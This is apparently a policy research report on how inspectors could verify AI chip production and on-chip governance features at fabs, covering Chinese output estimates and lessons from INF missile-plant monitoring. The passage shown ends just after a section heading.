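# Verifying at the fab that domestically made AI chips carry agreed governance features

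## What would inspectors at an AI chip fab have to confirm?

AI accelerators, or AI chips, are processors built for training and running large AI models. Specialist companies design them, and factories called fabs make them on wafers, which are thin discs of silicon. Training a frontier model takes thousands of these chips, and few fabs can produce them, so many proposals for international agreements on AI begin with the hardware. States would agree that every new AI chip must carry certain security features, and each state would declare how many chips it makes.

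Each party would then want to check the others. The United States would want to know which chips are made by SMIC (Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation), China's largest contract chipmaker, and China would want to know the same about fabs in the United States. One proposal is for a host state to open its fabs to inspectors from another state or an international body. No such regime exists. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), the international proposals are at the conceptual or early negotiation stage. Anyone judging the idea has to reason from those proposals, from the way factories make chips, and from older arms control treaties.

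### From design file to finished accelerator

Engineers describe a chip's circuit in code, and design software turns the code into a layout file that fixes every shape on every layer. The fab supplies a process design kit, a set of rules and component models specific to its production process. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), which concerns limits on research into better chips, suggests enlisting the fabs and the main design software suppliers (Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens EDA) as observers at this stage. A reviewer with the same access could open a layout and look for the agreed security circuits. But an arrangement with those three suppliers would do little about a Chinese chip designed with Chinese software.

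A mask shop then writes the layout onto a set of photomasks, the patterned plates the fab uses to print the design. Each layer needs one or more plates. An inspector could count the plates, seal them in storage and log each use, but it would be harder to tell which design a plate carries.

Each blank wafer that enters the production line counts as a wafer start. Machines coat the wafer, print a pattern on it with light, etch the pattern, treat the exposed silicon and polish the surface, then repeat the process for the next layer. The work takes hundreds of steps and usually two months or more. An inspector would see sealed boxes of wafers moving between machines on overhead rails. The inspector could easily count the boxes but would have trouble telling what is in them, because a half-finished accelerator wafer looks much like a half-finished wafer of phone processors, and one fab may make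 both.

Several proposals try to estimate production at this stage anyway. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, suggests fitting instruments to the machines or to their power supply. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, suggest a cruder method, which is to measure the floor area, count the lithography machines (the tools that print the patterns), and calculate the most the plant could produce. This maximum is weak evidence of how many AI chips a fab makes if it also makes other products. A plant that claims to spend half its capacity on phone chips could make many more AI chips than it declares without exceeding the maximum.

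When the last layer is finished, a machine touches each die, one rectangular circuit on the wafer, with fine probes to see whether it works. The share of dies that work is the yield. The manufacturer produces the first count of usable dies from this wafer test. An inspector could watch the test and copy the results, but which dies count as "usable" is partly a commercial decision, since manufacturers often sell imperfect dies with the broken sections switched off.

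The next plant cuts the wafer into dies and mounts the good ones on a substrate beside stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the fast memory that large AI models need. One accelerator may contain several compute dies, so the number of dies and the number of chips can differ. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) says in one place that a chip's outward appearance reveals little about its function, and in another that AI chips are easy to tell from phone chips by their large memory and their circuits for multiplying matrices. These statements are consistent because an inspector can see the memory stacks at the packaging plant but not at the fab, where they haven't yet been added.

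Packaging plants are often separate from the fab and sometimes have a different owner. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) therefore calls for secure and verifiable transport for wafers and later for dies, with a chain of custody (an unbroken record of who held each item). The last recorded holder is responsible for anything that goes missing. After packaging, the chip goes through a final test, when the manufacturer can load firmware, record the serial number and, if it has not done so earlier, install the chip's secret key. This stage, just before the chip ships, is the first at which an inspector can switch on a complete accelerator and query it electronically.

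The unit counted in an agreement about AI chips is the accelerator, but fabs usually ship wafers. Inspectors who checked only at the fab would know how many wafers left and would have to take the rest on trust, including how many accelerators were made from them.

### The features on the chip

No agreement specifies the governance features, meaning the hardware and firmware, that every chip would have to carry. But the proposals use the same few components, most of which rely on public-key cryptography. A device signs messages with a private key it never reveals, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature.

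The simplest feature is a unique identity, meaning a serial number, ideally backed by a private key that no other chip holds. Without one, inspectors cannot tell chips of the same model apart, and a register of who owns which chip is useless. Harack, Trager and colleagues write in *Verification for International AI Governance* that adhesive glitter and photographs might be enough to identify chips for a register that inspectors update only on rare visits.

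The root of trust is the small part of the chip that holds the secret key and checks the firmware, the low-level software that runs the hardware. In secure boot, fixed code checks the firmware's signature at power-on and starts the firmware only if an approved party signed it. Attestation uses both the root of trust and secure boot. A remote inspector sends a random number, and the chip returns a signed message covering that number, the chip's identity and the firmware it is running.

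Unlike features that only report on a chip, licensing controls its use, because the chip computes only while it holds a valid signed permission. Ansari describes a proposed design in which small blocks spread across the chip each hold a usage allowance that runs down with every authorised computation. Each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would take up less than 1 per cent of the 80 billion transistors in an H100, a widely used Nvidia accelerator. But Ansari lists this kind of on-chip metering among the mechanisms that still need research and development, and it is doubtful that even the simpler features would be secure against a determined state.

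For an inspector it matters a good deal when each part comes into being.

| Feature | Fixed in the silicon | Added later |
|---|---|---|
| Unique identity | Storage for the number and key, or a circuit that generates the key | The number and the key themselves |
| Root of trust | The isolated circuit and its permanent start-up code | The chip's secret key |
| Secure boot | The code that checks signatures, often with the approver's public key | The signed firmware and its updates |
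| Attestation | The circuits that measure the firmware and sign the message | The certificate for the chip's public key, and the list of approved firmware |
| Licensing | The counter and the circuit that stops or slows the chip | The licences, which a regulator must keep renewing |

An inspector who studies the design can confirm that the chip has a place for a key and a circuit to use it, but not who will generate the key or whether anybody will keep a copy. That is determined months later, at a test bench. If an inspector tests only finished chips, a valid signature shows that the right key is present, but a chip with a hidden switch in its layout that lets unapproved firmware run would produce the same result.

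### Completeness and integrity

Inspectors would have to confirm both that the host state has declared every chip it made (the completeness claim) and that every declared chip has the agreed features (the integrity claim). Baker uses "integrity" in nearly this sense, for chips that started with the right design and that nobody has tampered with since.

Suppose a host state declares 100,000 accelerators in a year but makes 120,000. Inspectors thoroughly test a random sample of the declared chips and find every one in order. This is good evidence about the 100,000 declared chips but no evidence about the other 20,000, which were never in the pool. The undeclared chips need no identity, secure boot or licence, so they would suit a secret project better than tampered chips would. They could also be enough for a serious violation, which Baker assumed, when estimating inspection costs in 2023,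 would take 10,000 to 100,000 chips running for a year.

If the same state declares all 120,000 chips but builds 12,000 of them with an altered root of trust that signs false reports, the count will be correct and inspectors will know where every chip is, but they will not know what a tenth of them are doing. Random sampling can help in principle. The chance that n draws all miss the altered chips is 0.9 to the power n, which falls below 10 per cent after only 22 draws. But this works only if an inspector can recognise an altered chip on the bench, and Harack and colleagues know of no way to prove an advanced chip compliant without destroying it.

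A failure of integrity can also hide a failure of completeness. Scher and Thiergart (2024) point out in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that anyone who extracts a chip's private key can make another chip pass for it. Two chips could then share one register entry without the register showing a discrepancy.

Whether an agreement needs both claims equally depends on how it monitors chips after they leave the factory. Scher and Thiergart describe a low-tech approach, in which inspectors and cameras watch chips in declared data centres, and a high-tech approach, in which the chips themselves report their location. The low-tech approach can work with weak governance features because it doesn't rely on the chips to monitor themselves, but the high-tech approach needs strong ones. Neither approach can work if there is a large stock of undeclared chips, so every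 version of the agreement depends on the completeness claim.

Completeness is also hard to prove because it requires showing that no other chips exist. Harack and colleagues note that secret production would make any account based on known chips misleading. But a country cannot use the same money and skilled people for both declared and secret production, so they argue that outsiders can at least estimate roughly how much could be hidden.

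### How the proposals developed

Two closely related papers introduced the idea of checking chips at the factory to the AI governance literature in 2023. Shavit's main subject was how to verify rules on large training runs, and the plan required inspectors to draw random samples from a list of all the specialised chips in the world. Shavit proposed a chip-owner directory, trusted by all parties, that would tie each chip's unique ID to its current owner. An international group of governments would build it by monitoring production lines at high-end fabs, of which there were then fewer than two dozen at the relevant level of technology, and by tracking wafers and dies through to the first owner. Supply-chain monitoring was also meant to give verifiers confidence in the security features on each chip. The proposal therefore covered both completeness and integrity, though it didn't use those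 terms.

Shavit suggested that designers use open-source roots of trust, so that a distrustful state could look for backdoors itself. Two such designs already existed: OpenTitan, from a Google project, and Caliptra, which Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and AMD had agreed to adopt. Even with an open design, someone still has to show that the fab printed that design and nothing else.

Baker covered the factory side in much more detail, in an appendix on how states could verify accounts of AI chips. The hypothetical agreement requires states to build in the agreed features, keep data-centre chips at permitted kinds of site, and declare both the chips and the machines that make them. A state could cheat by moving declared chips to an undeclared location or by making chips in secret, which would require a false count, an undeclared machine or an undeclared site. Baker matches each of these four routes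 with verification methods, most of which closely resemble those in nuclear arms control.

| Route to cheating | What the host state does | Detection methods in Baker's appendix |
|---|---|---|
| Under-reported output | Declares the fab and its machines, but reports fewer chips than they make | Instruments on the machines or their power supply; monitoring of material purchases; portal monitoring |
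| Undeclared machines at a declared fab | Runs extra equipment, perhaps in a concealed room | Searches for machines; checks of the building against its declared plan; monitoring of purchases; portal monitoring |
| Undeclared fab | Keeps a whole plant secret | National technical means; monitoring of suppliers' sales; challenge inspections |
| Diversion after production | Removes declared chips from storage, data centres or transit, or only pretends to destroy them | Random checks of chip IDs; video surveillance; inspectors present at destruction |

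Three of these terms come from arms control. Portal monitoring is the continuous inspection of everything that leaves a plant through its declared gates, with patrols of the perimeter. National technical means are a state's own satellites and other remote intelligence. A challenge inspection is a visit to a suspected site, usually at short notice.

Baker counts at least five layers of defence against the possession of many undeclared chips: two or more against each way of getting chips to a secret location, two or more against each way of keeping and using them there, and human sources such as interviews and tips. Inspections of randomly chosen chips, video surveillance, and human sources form three layers against tampering with declared chips. On this basis, Baker tentatively considers the whole system highly reliable, but stresses that it illustrates what is possible and is not a policy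 recommendation.

The tally makes the integrity claim look stronger than it is. Cameras in a data centre can catch someone opening a chip, but not a flaw that was in the silicon when it left the fab. Random inspections could find such a flaw only with a test for it, which the appendix does not provide. Baker raises the possibility of examining the chip-making machines to confirm that they build in the right features, but concedes that this might be much harder, more disruptive and a greater threat to secrets.

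The fourth route should also include earlier diversion. Baker considers the diversion of finished chips from storage sites and data centres, but a cheating state could divert wafers or dies sooner, by sending a box of wafers to an unlisted packaging plant or by recording good dies as scrap. Shavit's chain of custody for wafers and dies covers some of that gap.

In 2024 Wasil and colleagues listed fab inspections as one of ten verification methods. Inspectors would determine how many chips a plant makes and of what kind, and confirm that the chips follow any agreed hardware rules. To check compliance with the rules, Wasil and colleagues suggest examining a sample of chips, potentially midway through production. They don't explain the timing, but there is a good engineering reason for it, because later layers of metal cover the earlier ones. The closest precedent for a factory visit is an inspection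 by the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, whose inspectors tour a plant, agree on a plan, examine the site and review its records. Wasil and colleagues list concealed manufacturing capability as the evasion technique for fabs, which is Baker's second or third route.

In November of the same year, Scher and Thiergart assumed a tougher opponent, a state willing to spend billions of dollars to evade the rules. Their fab inspectors would check that the plant applies the agreed on-chip measures, has the capacity it claims, and makes and ships nothing unauthorised. They would supplement the inspections with a register of production facilities, custody records, joint review of chip designs and tests of finished chips. They included the design reviews and chip tests because a state might plant a backdoor during production.

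By 2025 the two claims regularly appeared together. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) lists fab inspections to enforce a maximum number of chips or a set of authorised designs, and separately lists verifying that new chips include governance mechanisms built to specification. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) concentrates on the count. It describes a global registry of production volumes, technical specifications and sales records, and a system for tracing the main inputs to chipmaking.

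Confidence in the integrity claim was meanwhile falling. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) treats security features on the chip as only one of six largely independent layers of verification, alongside external monitoring devices and methods that rely on people, such as whistleblower programmes. Of the open research problems it lists, the one a fab inspector would most want solved is how to compare a scanned chip layout with the code that describes the design. Harack and colleagues conclude that advanced chips are very difficult to verify unless the parties build them cooperatively, and expect chipmakers and their governments to resist such cooperation because it could expose trade secrets.

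The fullest treaty language so far is Article VI of the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants a halt to the development of superintelligent AI. Under the article, a technical body coordinates monitoring of chip production, from the fabrication of processors and HBM through testing, packaging and assembly, to track every new chip until it is in a declared facility. Where tracking is not feasible or not in place, production of AI chips must stop until the technical body is satisfied. An executive council, with the United States and China as its first members, may also cap annual output. A companion article treats broken chips as working ones until the technical body certifies their destruction.

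The stop rule is the strongest part of Article VI because it puts the burden on the host state, which cannot make chips without monitoring. But the parties would still have to write an annex specifying the monitoring methods and defining AI chips and the facilities that make them, so what inspectors would do at the fab remains undefined. Scher and colleagues also acknowledge that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist.

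Work from 2026 has mostly reviewed the state of the field. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compared eight proposals for international agreements and found that six included some form of chip production tracking but only three included fab inspections. They consider production tracking technically sufficient today, leaving aside legal, commercial and sovereignty problems, because so few companies can make the necessary parts and production could be halted in the worst case. *The Closing Window* (2026) argues that the same concentration helps because it leaves fewer facilities to monitor, and warns that chip monitoring mechanisms must get beyond prototypes and withstand attacks by states. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes using export controls to try out verification methods before any broader agreement needs them.

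These arguments rely heavily on the supply chain being concentrated, which is mainly true of the chain around TSMC, the Taiwanese company that fabricates almost all of the most advanced processors. A state that builds its own fabs, packaging plants and memory industry is leaving that chain. Scher and colleagues briefly acknowledge this, noting that China has an emerging domestic supply chain that already produces some notable AI chips.

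## Which Chinese plants make AI chips, and how many do they make?

Any inspection of Chinese AI chips would start with SMIC. In March 2026 it was still the only Chinese company able to make chips on a 7 nm-class process, according to a Reuters story in Dawn, *China chipmaker readies 7 nm production as Beijing ramps up self-sufficiency drive* (2026). Other companies were preparing to follow, but most of what outsiders know about them comes from unnamed sources.

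The label "7 nm" is a poor basis for deciding which plants an agreement covers. Grunewald and Phenicie (2023) explain in *Introduction to AI chip making in China* that it names a generation of technology, much as 4G and 5G do, and no longer matches any dimension on the chip. A company could escape a rule about "7 nm fabs" by renaming its process. The Chinese memory maker CXMT changed a process name from 17 or 18.5 nm to 19 nm while US export rules restricted memory at 18 nm, according to Patel, Eliahou Ontiveros and Kundojjala (2024) in *Fab Whack-A-Mole*. A rule based on transistor density would be harder to evade. The research organisation Epoch AI puts SMIC's best process in mass production, N+3, at 113 million transistors per square millimetre, about half the density of TSMC's N3P.

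### The fabs and packaging plants

SMIC first made 7 nm-class chips in Shanghai, and its co-chief executive Liang Mong-Song has guided the effort to repeat this in Beijing, according to three people cited in Nikkei Asia's *China aims for fivefold increase in advanced chip output*. Tom's Hardware's *China to increase leading edge chip output by 5x in two years* adds Shenzhen to these locations, citing the semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis. An executive told Nikkei Asia that SMIC does not explicitly describe any of its plants as advanced. An agreement would therefore require SMIC to identify its advanced plants, which it has so far avoided doing.

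The evidence that SMIC makes such chips at all is much firmer, because analysts can buy the products and take them apart. *Huawei Kirin 9030 shows SMIC's 7nm gains and ongoing efficiency gap* (Lee, 2026) reports on a teardown of a Huawei phone processor that SMIC makes on its N+3 process. A teardown can identify the process, but not the building where the chip was made or the number of wafers produced.

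Hua Hong Group, China's second-largest chipmaker, is the most likely addition to the list. Its subsidiary Huali was preparing a 7 nm process at Fab 6 in Shanghai with help from Huawei, according to the sources in Dawn, and planned to reach a few thousand wafers a month by the end of 2026. The AI chip designer Biren was already using the line for a prototype. The company's website still listed only 22 and 28 nm processes for the plant, so inspectors who drew up their list from public company information would have left out Fab 6.

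The fabs linked to Huawei are harder to assess. TrendForce's *China Reportedly to Triple AI Chip Output Next Year* (2025), summarising the Financial Times, described three plants that would supply Huawei, one due to start by the end of 2025 and two in 2026. Their ownership was unclear, and Huawei denied planning a fab of its own. In SemiAnalysis's *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (2025), Patel, Kourabi and colleagues said they believed Huawei owned and ran these fabs. They cited reporting that the fabs' combined output could exceed SMIC's in 2026.

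Later reports describe more modest operations. In February 2026 Nikkei Asia described one Huawei-linked company, PengXinWei, as a base for research and pilot production, and said another, Dongguan Guangmao, aimed to make chips more advanced than 10 nm. Inspectors would want access to both, but there is no good public evidence that either was making accelerators in volume.

Even less is known about packaging. Epoch AI names JCET, Tongfu and Huatian as firms that have built up China's packaging expertise, but doesn't link any of them to Huawei's accelerators. Yicai Global's *Chinese AI Chipmakers Turn to Domestic Suppliers Amid Tighter US Export Controls* reports that Biren buys both fabrication and packaging in China, but doesn't name the plants. US rules that took effect on 19 November 2026 tightened controls on foundries and packaging companies, which may push more of this work to Chinese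 plants. The lack of information about packaging matters more than uncertainty about a pilot fab, because the packaging plant is where dies become accelerators that can be counted.

Inspectors would also encounter many different chip designs. *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity* (Liang and Li, 2026) describes competition among many designers besides Huawei. Ma (2026) reports in *China's chip push gains momentum as breakthroughs spread*, published in the state-run Global Times, that one designer, MetaX, has mass-produced its C600 since May on what the company calls an entirely domestic process. Two people told Nikkei Asia that central and local governments help decide how much capacity each designer gets, and that Huawei comes first. If so, Chinese officials already hold allocation records that inspectors could compare with a declaration.

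### Wafer capacity and yield

Estimates of current capacity differ by more than a factor of two. In September 2025, Patel and colleagues estimated that SMIC's capacity at 7 nm and below would reach 45,000 wafers a month by the end of 2025, 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027, and called these figures conservative. In February 2026, two people told Nikkei Asia that China was producing fewer than 20,000 advanced wafers and wanted to reach 100,000 within one or two years. Nikkei Asia didn't specify a time period for these figures, but Tom's Hardware interpreted them as monthly.

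The figures may differ partly because SemiAnalysis models capacity, while the people who spoke to Nikkei Asia described output. A line with newly installed machines can have much more capacity than output. The sources may also define "advanced" differently. An inspector could settle both points in a few days at the fab, but it is hard to tell from outside which figure is more accurate.

Yield is even more uncertain. Analysts cited in Dawn call SMIC's 7 nm yields weak, and Patel and colleagues call them poor, but neither gives a measured figure. Patel and colleagues attribute the poor yields to an immature process, export controls and the large size of AI dies.

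In an example from Epoch AI, 70 per cent of the 137-square-millimetre dies for a Huawei phone chip work. If defects are equally common on a wafer of larger dies, and yield falls exponentially with area, only 12 per cent of 800-square-millimetre dies would work. The same formula gives about 18 per cent for the 665-square-millimetre dies in Huawei's main accelerator of 2025 and 35 per cent for the 400-square-millimetre dies in its 2026 successor. These figures are not estimates of SMIC's real yield, because the 70 per cent is an assumption and manufacturers can sell some imperfect dies. But switching to the smaller die would alone roughly double the share that work, so an outsider who missed the change would badly misjudge output.

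### Huawei's accelerators

Huawei's AI chips are called Ascend. The older 910B has one compute die, and the 910C, the main model of 2025, has two. The Ascend 950 followed in 2026 in two versions that use the same compute die. Epoch AI thinks the 950PR, in mass production since the first quarter, uses a slower kind of memory that is easier to obtain than HBM. The 950DT, planned for the fourth quarter, has faster memory.

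Huawei now plans to release a new Ascend generation every year. Peddie (2026), in *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*, reports that the Ascend 960 will come in two versions and that Huawei has brought the training version forward by three quarters, while admitting that supply can't keep up with demand. Ma gives the new date as the first quarter of 2027. Epoch AI expects the 970 in late 2028, the 980 in 2029 and the 990 in 2030. The 990 would be the first Ascend to stack compute dies, so inspectors could no longer count its dies by looking down at an open package.

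Published figures for Ascend output measure different things. For example, RCR Wireless' *Huawei to double output of Ascend AI chips* relays a press report about dies, while the SemiAnalysis and Epoch AI models estimate the number of finished chips.

| Source | Date | What it counts | Number | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and colleagues | September 2025 | Chips shipped in 2024 | 507,000 | Model of die and memory supply |
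| Patel and colleagues | September 2025 | Chips shipped in 2025 | 805,000 | Same model, with part of the year still to come |
| Patel and colleagues | September 2025 | Chips in 2026 if all the HBM came from CXMT | 250,000 to 300,000 | Forecast of CXMT's output |
| RCR Wireless | September 2025 | Dies in 2026 | Up to 1.6 million | Press report |
| Epoch AI | September 2026 | Chips produced in 2025 | 800,000 | Own estimate |
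| Epoch AI | September 2026 | Chips produced in 2026 | 1.5 million | Separate estimate for each source of memory |

If each accelerator took two dies, the 1.6 million dies would make only 800,000 accelerators. The dies would not all have to be new, either. According to a Bloomberg report republished by IEEE ComSoc, Huawei's projections for 2025 and 2026 included dies already in its inventory, along with internal estimates of yield. Such a projection counts the dies Huawei hoped to have available, which can be well above the number SMIC makes in a year.

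Different assumptions about memory explain most of the difference between the two forecasts for 2026. Patel and colleagues expected Huawei to run out of foreign HBM by the end of 2025. Epoch AI forecasts 750,000 950PR chips that need no HBM, 430,000 910Cs with stockpiled or smuggled HBM, 240,000 950DTs with Chinese HBM, and another 80,000 950DTs with smuggled HBM. Its figure for 950DTs with Chinese HBM is close to the SemiAnalysis forecast for chips with Chinese HBM, so the two forecasts are roughly the same for the part of production that both cover.

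The total of 1.5 million also matches a Wall Street Journal report of how many chips Huawei expected to ship, but the match is weaker confirmation than it looks because half of Epoch AI's total, the 950PRs, comes from another press report about Huawei's own plans. If those plans slip, both figures will be too high. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026), a summary of the Epoch AI study, puts the total at a quarter of Nvidia's.

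Epoch AI assumes five months pass between starting a memory wafer and finishing the accelerator, so some wafers started in late 2026 will become chips in 2027. A declaration of annual production would have to specify the stage at which a chip is counted.

Other domestic designers get much less attention. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei accounts for about 80 per cent of China's domestic AI computing power, and puts Huawei's 2026 output at the equivalent of 880,000 Nvidia H100s. If the share is right, the other designers together add the equivalent of about 220,000 H100s. That figure is a poor guide to how many physical chips they make, because the chips' performance varies widely.

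### What SMIC publishes

SMIC is a listed company and reports its results every quarter. In the third quarter of 2026, it had revenue of $3.19 billion, used 97.3 per cent of its capacity and sold about 3.03 million wafers, according to 凤凰网's *中芯国际三季度收入毛利率超指引，净利润环比下降10.6%* (2026), a Chinese news report. Its monthly capacity was 1.117 million wafers. The wafer figures are in "8-inch equivalents", which convert wafers of different sizes by area. Each 12-inch wafer, the size advanced fabs use, counts as 2.25 units.

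SMIC's published total capacity does not show how much is for advanced chips. The SemiAnalysis forecast of 60,000 advanced wafers a month for 2026 would be about 12 per cent of SMIC's capacity, while 20,000, the upper limit Nikkei Asia was given for the whole country, would be 4 per cent. The total is compatible with either figure. In the third quarter alone, capacity rose by some 20,000 units, equal to about 9,000 12-inch wafers a month, and the total does not show whether any of that was for 7 nm.

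SMIC's revenue breakdown doesn't help much either, because it has no category for data-centre processors. *中芯国际(688981)2026年三季度业绩点评* (付 and 王, 2026), an Everbright Securities note, divides the revenue among phones, computers and tablets, consumer electronics, connected and wearable devices, and industry and cars.

Even when SMIC talks about AI-related products, it may not mean accelerators. In *SMIC's Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates* (Ma 2026), co-chief executive Zhao Haijun gives BCD chips (a type used to manage power), specialty memory and controllers as examples. These can go into AI servers, but they aren't accelerators. SMIC could also move wafers from phone processors to accelerators on the same 7 nm line without changing its reported capacity.

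### The dies that came from TSMC

Counting SMIC's wafers would have given the wrong number of Ascend chips in 2024 and 2025. According to Epoch AI, Huawei bought roughly $500 million worth of 7 nm wafers from TSMC in 2024 through an intermediary, Sophgo, despite US export controls. A teardown later found TSMC's dies inside the 910C.

Outsiders at first underestimated the scale. In October 2024 Patel and colleagues wrote of thousands of wafers and considered the volume low compared with SMIC's production of the 910B. By September 2025 SemiAnalysis put the total at more than 2.9 million dies, or more than 36,000 wafers at around 80 dies per wafer. Patel and colleagues concluded that Huawei's production in both years would have been much lower without this "die bank".

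On the SemiAnalysis figures, Huawei shipped about 1.3 million accelerators over the two years, which needed between 2 million and 2.2 million compute dies, depending on how many of the 2024 chips were 910Cs. The stock of TSMC dies could have met that whole need if enough of the dies worked. In fact Huawei used dies from both companies, and Patel and colleagues expected SMIC to make enough dies in 2025 for about 1.5 million accelerators, many of which would have to wait for memory. The number of accelerators that left the packaging plants is therefore almost no help in estimating how many wafers SMIC made.

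If an inspector found more accelerators than SMIC's wafers could explain, they might suspect a secret fab when the extra dies came from old stock. A cheating state could also claim that dies from a secret fab were old stock. To prevent this, an agreement would need a verified inventory of all loose dies and uncut wafers, whoever made them, on the day it took effect. It would need this inventory even though Patel and colleagues expected the TSMC dies to run out by about mid-2026 and Epoch AI assumes that Huawei will use up its stockpile of foreign parts that year.

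### How far apart the estimates are

Estimates of Huawei's Ascend output for 2025 run from 200,000 chips to about 800,000. Patel and colleagues rejected the lower figure, which had been reported elsewhere, as far off. Their forecasts for 2026 ranged from 300,000 chips, if CXMT's supply of high-bandwidth memory were the limit, to more than 5 million, if Huawei could find memory for every die. Epoch AI's later figure of 1.5 million is based on better information, but its uncertainty range is still wide. The total computing power of Huawei's output is less than 4 per cent of Nvidia's in the median case and 6 per cent at the upper extreme.

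These margins are large compared with the cheating that inspectors would need to detect. Baker's range for a serious violation goes up to 100,000 chips, which is less than 7 per cent of Epoch AI's estimate for 2026. If China made 1.5 million Ascend chips and declared 1.4 million, no outside estimate published so far would be precise enough to reveal the difference.

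## What did inspectors at missile plants learn about counting production?

Inspections at missile plants are the closest precedent for counting the output of another state's factory. In July 1988 American inspectors began watching the gates of a Soviet missile plant at Votkinsk, near the Urals, and Soviet inspectors began watching a plant at Magna, Utah. The Americans stayed until December 2009. They had no right to enter the plant, so their experience is a good test of how much a state can learn about production from the gate alone.

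The inspections began under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, in which the United States and the Soviet Union gave up all ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. By May 1991 they had destroyed 2,692 missiles. Inspectors could watch the missiles being destroyed, but each side also wanted to know that the other was not building replacements.

### At the factory gates

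Votkinsk was the harder plant to monitor because it was still making missiles. It had assembled the SS-20, which the treaty banned, and kept assembling the SS-25, an intercontinental missile the treaty allowed. The United States no longer assembled anything similar, so Soviet inspectors went to Hercules Plant No. 1 at Magna, which had made rocket motors for the banned Pershing II until 1987.

According to the Federation of American Scientists' *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections*, a chapter of an official US history, each side could keep up to 30 inspectors at the other's plant, day and night, for up to 13 years to watch the gates and patrol the perimeter. Colonel Douglas Englund arrived at Votkinsk on 2 July with the first American team of 24. A Soviet team of 22 reached Utah the same day and started work on 5 July. The Americans worked in shifts of four, patrolled a 4.7-kilometre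 perimeter, and had a compound 50 yards from the plant's main exit, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Initial Inspections at Votkinsk*.

The treaty made the plants easier to watch. Under the inspection protocol in the U.S. State Department's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty (INF Treaty)*, the host had to maintain an agreed perimeter and send every vehicle that could hold a banned missile through a single portal. The portal could have at most one road and one railway line, within 50 metres of each other. The site could have at most two other exits, both with sensors, and aircraft could land inside only in an emergency. Baker adds that the rules banned open underground passages out of the site.

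Inspectors could weigh and measure any vehicle leaving through the portal, but they could search only those large and heavy enough to hold a banned missile or its longest stage. At Magna the size threshold was that of the Pershing II's first stage, 3.68 metres long and 1.02 metres in diameter. The two sides later cut the length to 3.25 metres. Some 400 to 500 vehicles entered and left Magna each week, according to the Federation of American Scientists, and the size rule let inspectors pass ordinary cars without searching them.

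If a vehicle was big enough to hold a missile but the host said it didn't, inspectors could look inside. The host then had to prove that any large container or covered object was harmless. This burden of proof is probably the most useful part of the protocol for anyone designing a fab inspection.

### Telling two missiles apart

The SS-25 and the SS-20 had similar first stages and travelled in similar canisters and railcars. The clearest difference was inside the canister, since the SS-20 had two stages and the SS-25 had three. The second stage was 2.87 metres long on the SS-20 and 3.07 metres long on the SS-25. American negotiators worried that the Soviet Union might ship an SS-20 inside an SS-25 canister, which an inspector could not rule out by measuring the canister from the outside.

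The treaty therefore allowed the Americans to open a canister eight times a year and look at the missile inside. This helped deter cheating but could easily miss a disguised missile. Suppose the plant shipped 40 missiles a year (an invented figure) and one of them was a disguised SS-20. Eight random openings would have a 20 per cent chance of finding it. With five disguised missiles the chance would rise to about 69 per cent, but by then the Soviet Union could have had four or five new SS-20s.

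The treaty also let the inspectors image every canister that the host declared to contain a large missile. For this the Americans brought CargoScan, an X-ray machine big enough for a railcar. A cable pulled the car through the building while the machine measured the length and diameter of the missile's second stage. The US government did not consider its monitoring fully operational without CargoScan.

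CargoScan, the inspectors' most important instrument, took much longer to set up than the rest of their equipment. By June 1989 they were using traffic gates, closed-circuit television and infrared profilers, which measure a vehicle's outline. But the scanner still needed buildings, safety tests and Soviet approval of its technical documents, according to the Federation of American Scientists. The Federation also records that the two governments agreed on detailed procedures on 21 December 1989 and that the final X-ray equipment went in the next month. By then the Americans had been at the gate for a year and a half.

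### The dispute of March 1990

In February 1990 the Americans declared CargoScan ready. Soviet officials disagreed, raising concerns about storing images on magnetic tape, joint operating procedures and X-ray safety. Justin Lifflander, one of the inspectors, recalls in The Moscow Times' *The Curious Incident of the Cat and the Missile* (2015) that the Soviets also worried about how the X-rays might affect the missile's solid fuel and what design details the images might reveal.

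On 1 March a railcar carrying a missile came out of the gate. The Americans measured it and asked to scan it, but the Soviet side refused to move it into the scanner. The two sides agreed to move the car into a nearby building, where inspectors watched it constantly while their governments negotiated. The plant faced fines from the Defence Ministry for late delivery. Lifflander remembers Soviet staff putting the bill at $27,000 and asking, half in jest, whether the Americans would help pay it.

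On 9 March the Soviet side said the car would leave. The American commander protested and asked to see inside the canister. Soviet staff opened it, and the inspectors saw three stages, as expected in an SS-25. The car then left unscanned. Two more missile cars left the same day after a manual inspection but no scan, according to the Federation of American Scientists, and the US secretary of state lodged an official protest.

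Experts from both countries then spent five days at Votkinsk and agreed on procedural changes that met the Soviet concerns without reducing what the scanner could do under the treaty. The scanner was in use on railcars by the end of March. Lifflander says the Americans classed the incident as a treaty "ambiguity" rather than a violation, which may have made it easier to settle.

Both sides had accepted imaging in principle in 1987 but still came close to a breakdown over how to run the machine. A fab agreement would carry the same risk. Chipmakers could object that X-rays might damage their circuits or expose their designs, and they would have customers waiting. The parties would do better to test the instruments together before the agreement takes effect, and to decide by then what happens to a shipment when a machine is out of order. At Votkinsk, inspectors could fall back on their right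 to open a canister, which worked for the first car.

### START and the end of monitoring

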